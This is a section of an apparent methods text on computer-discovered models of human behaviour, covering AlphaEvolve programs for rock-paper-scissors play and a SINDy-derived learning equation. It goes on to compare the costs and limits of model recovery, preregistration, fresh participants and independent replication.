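### Programs and equations found by computer

Computers can now propose the theories as well, which makes revision much faster. But researchers may then compare thousands of candidates on the same data, so the quality of the final test matters more.

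Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps those that score well. The data came from 411 people who had played rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents, usually for 300 rounds. Each program predicted a player's next move using at most ten adjustable numbers and was scored on accuracy and simplicity.

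The best program predicted people's moves much better than an established learning model, and about as well as a neural network. A simpler program was almost as accurate. It learns how well each move has worked and tracks how often the opponent plays rock, paper or scissors. The corresponding programs for the strongest language models in the study also track which move the opponent tends to play after which. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why those models won more often than people.

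The researchers ran the search on the odd-numbered games and kept the even-numbered ones for evaluation. Most people had played only one game, so the two halves contained largely different people. But the researchers also refitted each program's adjustable numbers on half of the evaluation games before testing it on the other half, and they used the evaluation scores to pick the best of three search runs and to identify the simpler program. The resulting bias is probably small, because there were only three finalists and the same rule applied to the rival methods. The test supports the structure of the programs, but it doesn't show that the fitted numbers carry over to new people, let alone to a new game.

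Wang and colleagues also found that the simple programs came close to reproducing people's win rates. However, the programs chose each move after seeing the real history of the game. Centaur passed the same kind of test but then did badly when run on its own. The study had no new participants, and the researchers leave other games to future work. They describe the programs as hypotheses about how people choose. That seems right, because many programs of different complexity predicted almost equally well.

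LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, searched for an equation instead of a program. Participants inspected 100 phones from a factory, one at a time, and after each they estimated the chance that the next would work. An algorithm called SINDy chose from a list of possible terms, such as the current estimate, its square and the time elapsed, and kept adding terms until another one barely reduced the error. For the first 455 people it found

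change in Q = 0.11r − 0.24Q²,

where Q is the estimate and r is 1 for a working phone and 0 for a broken one. (The paper prints the left-hand side as the next value of Q, but its later analysis treats it as the change.) In the standard learning rule, the change is a fixed fraction of r − Q.

Strangely, the equation implies that even if every phone works, Q stops rising at √(0.11/0.24), or about 68 per cent. Someone who has seen a thousand working phones in a row would still expect almost a third of the next ones to be broken. LaFollette and colleagues propose testing this with a long run of working phones, which is an excellent test because the results could clearly show that the equation is wrong.

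They validated the equation in three ways:

- They ran SINDy on simulated learners who followed known rules, to check that it could recover those rules.
- They repeated the experiment with 177 new people and larger changes in the factory's quality. SINDy found the same form, with 0.10 and 0.17 as the numbers. Neither study was preregistered.
- They put the new rule into the models from nine published datasets, most of which involved choosing between options. It fitted eight of them better, even after a penalty for extra parameters.

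The pattern's repetition in a second sample is good evidence that it is more than chance. The nine datasets show that the form is useful outside the phone task, but the researchers refitted its parameters to each participant and compared how well the models fitted, without predicting held-out choices. Squaring Q is also doubtful, because most participants were fitted better when the researchers let the power vary between people. The power then averaged about 1.5 in the first study and 1.4 in the second.

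The new rule also changed the conclusion drawn from one dataset. The original researchers had found that people planned ahead about as much for large rewards as for small ones. LaFollette and colleagues disagreed, and with their own learning rule they found less planning for large rewards, as they had expected. They may be right, but because the choice of model can change the finding, there is a strong reason to commit to an analysis before seeing the data.

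### What each check costs and catches

| Check | Main cost | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recovery | Computing time | Rivals that the experiment can't separate | An explanation nobody included |
| Preregistration | A few days of planning | Predictions and analyses adjusted to the results | A bad experiment, planned in advance |
| Fresh participants | Payment and recruitment | Overfitting to earlier people | Faults in the task or the software |
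| Independent replication | A second team's time and money | Faults specific to one team, its software or its participants | Assumptions that both teams share |

Model recovery should come first because it needs no participants. It extends the parameter recovery check from parameter values to whole models. The modeller simulates data from each competing model, fits all the models to each simulated dataset, and counts how often the model that generated the data fits best. In the helping game, this would show that an experiment that varies only the cost can't distinguish concern for the partner from enjoyment of helping. In Clean Up, it would show whether the modeller can distinguish agents that care about reputation from agents that dislike being ahead. This would require many training runs, but it could prevent a useless experiment.

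Schreiber, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing experimental design through Bayes factor design analysis*, describe a related check on the size of an experiment. Before running the experiment, they simulate it many times to see how strongly the data is likely to favour one hypothesis over another. If most simulations don't clearly favour either hypothesis, researchers can add participants or change the task.

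Of the four, preregistration brings the most benefit for the effort. It takes very little work, and it would show when researchers add something afterwards, like the round-number habit that Evans and Ganesh gave their trading agents. For the loop, the preregistered plan should include the trained agents themselves, the number of training runs and the measure of success, because changing any of these can change the result.

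Recruiting new participants costs far more for group experiments than for individual tasks. The second phone study recruited 206 people at $4 each, or $824 before bonuses. The 120 people in Clean Up earned about £3,700 in total but formed only 24 groups. Independent replication costs even more, so it makes most sense for findings that other researchers plan to build on or that someone wants to use in designing a real policy.

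With a fixed budget, more rounds mean a weaker test in each. Suppose researchers can afford 120 groups for the flower game and want to predict how often the field survives. If the true rate is 65 per cent, a single test with all 120 groups has a standard error of about 4 points. With six rounds of 20 groups, each round would have a standard error of about 11 points, so the researchers would often revise their agents in response to chance. They would do better to revise mostly with simulations and cheap individual tasks, and to save the groups for one or two large tests.
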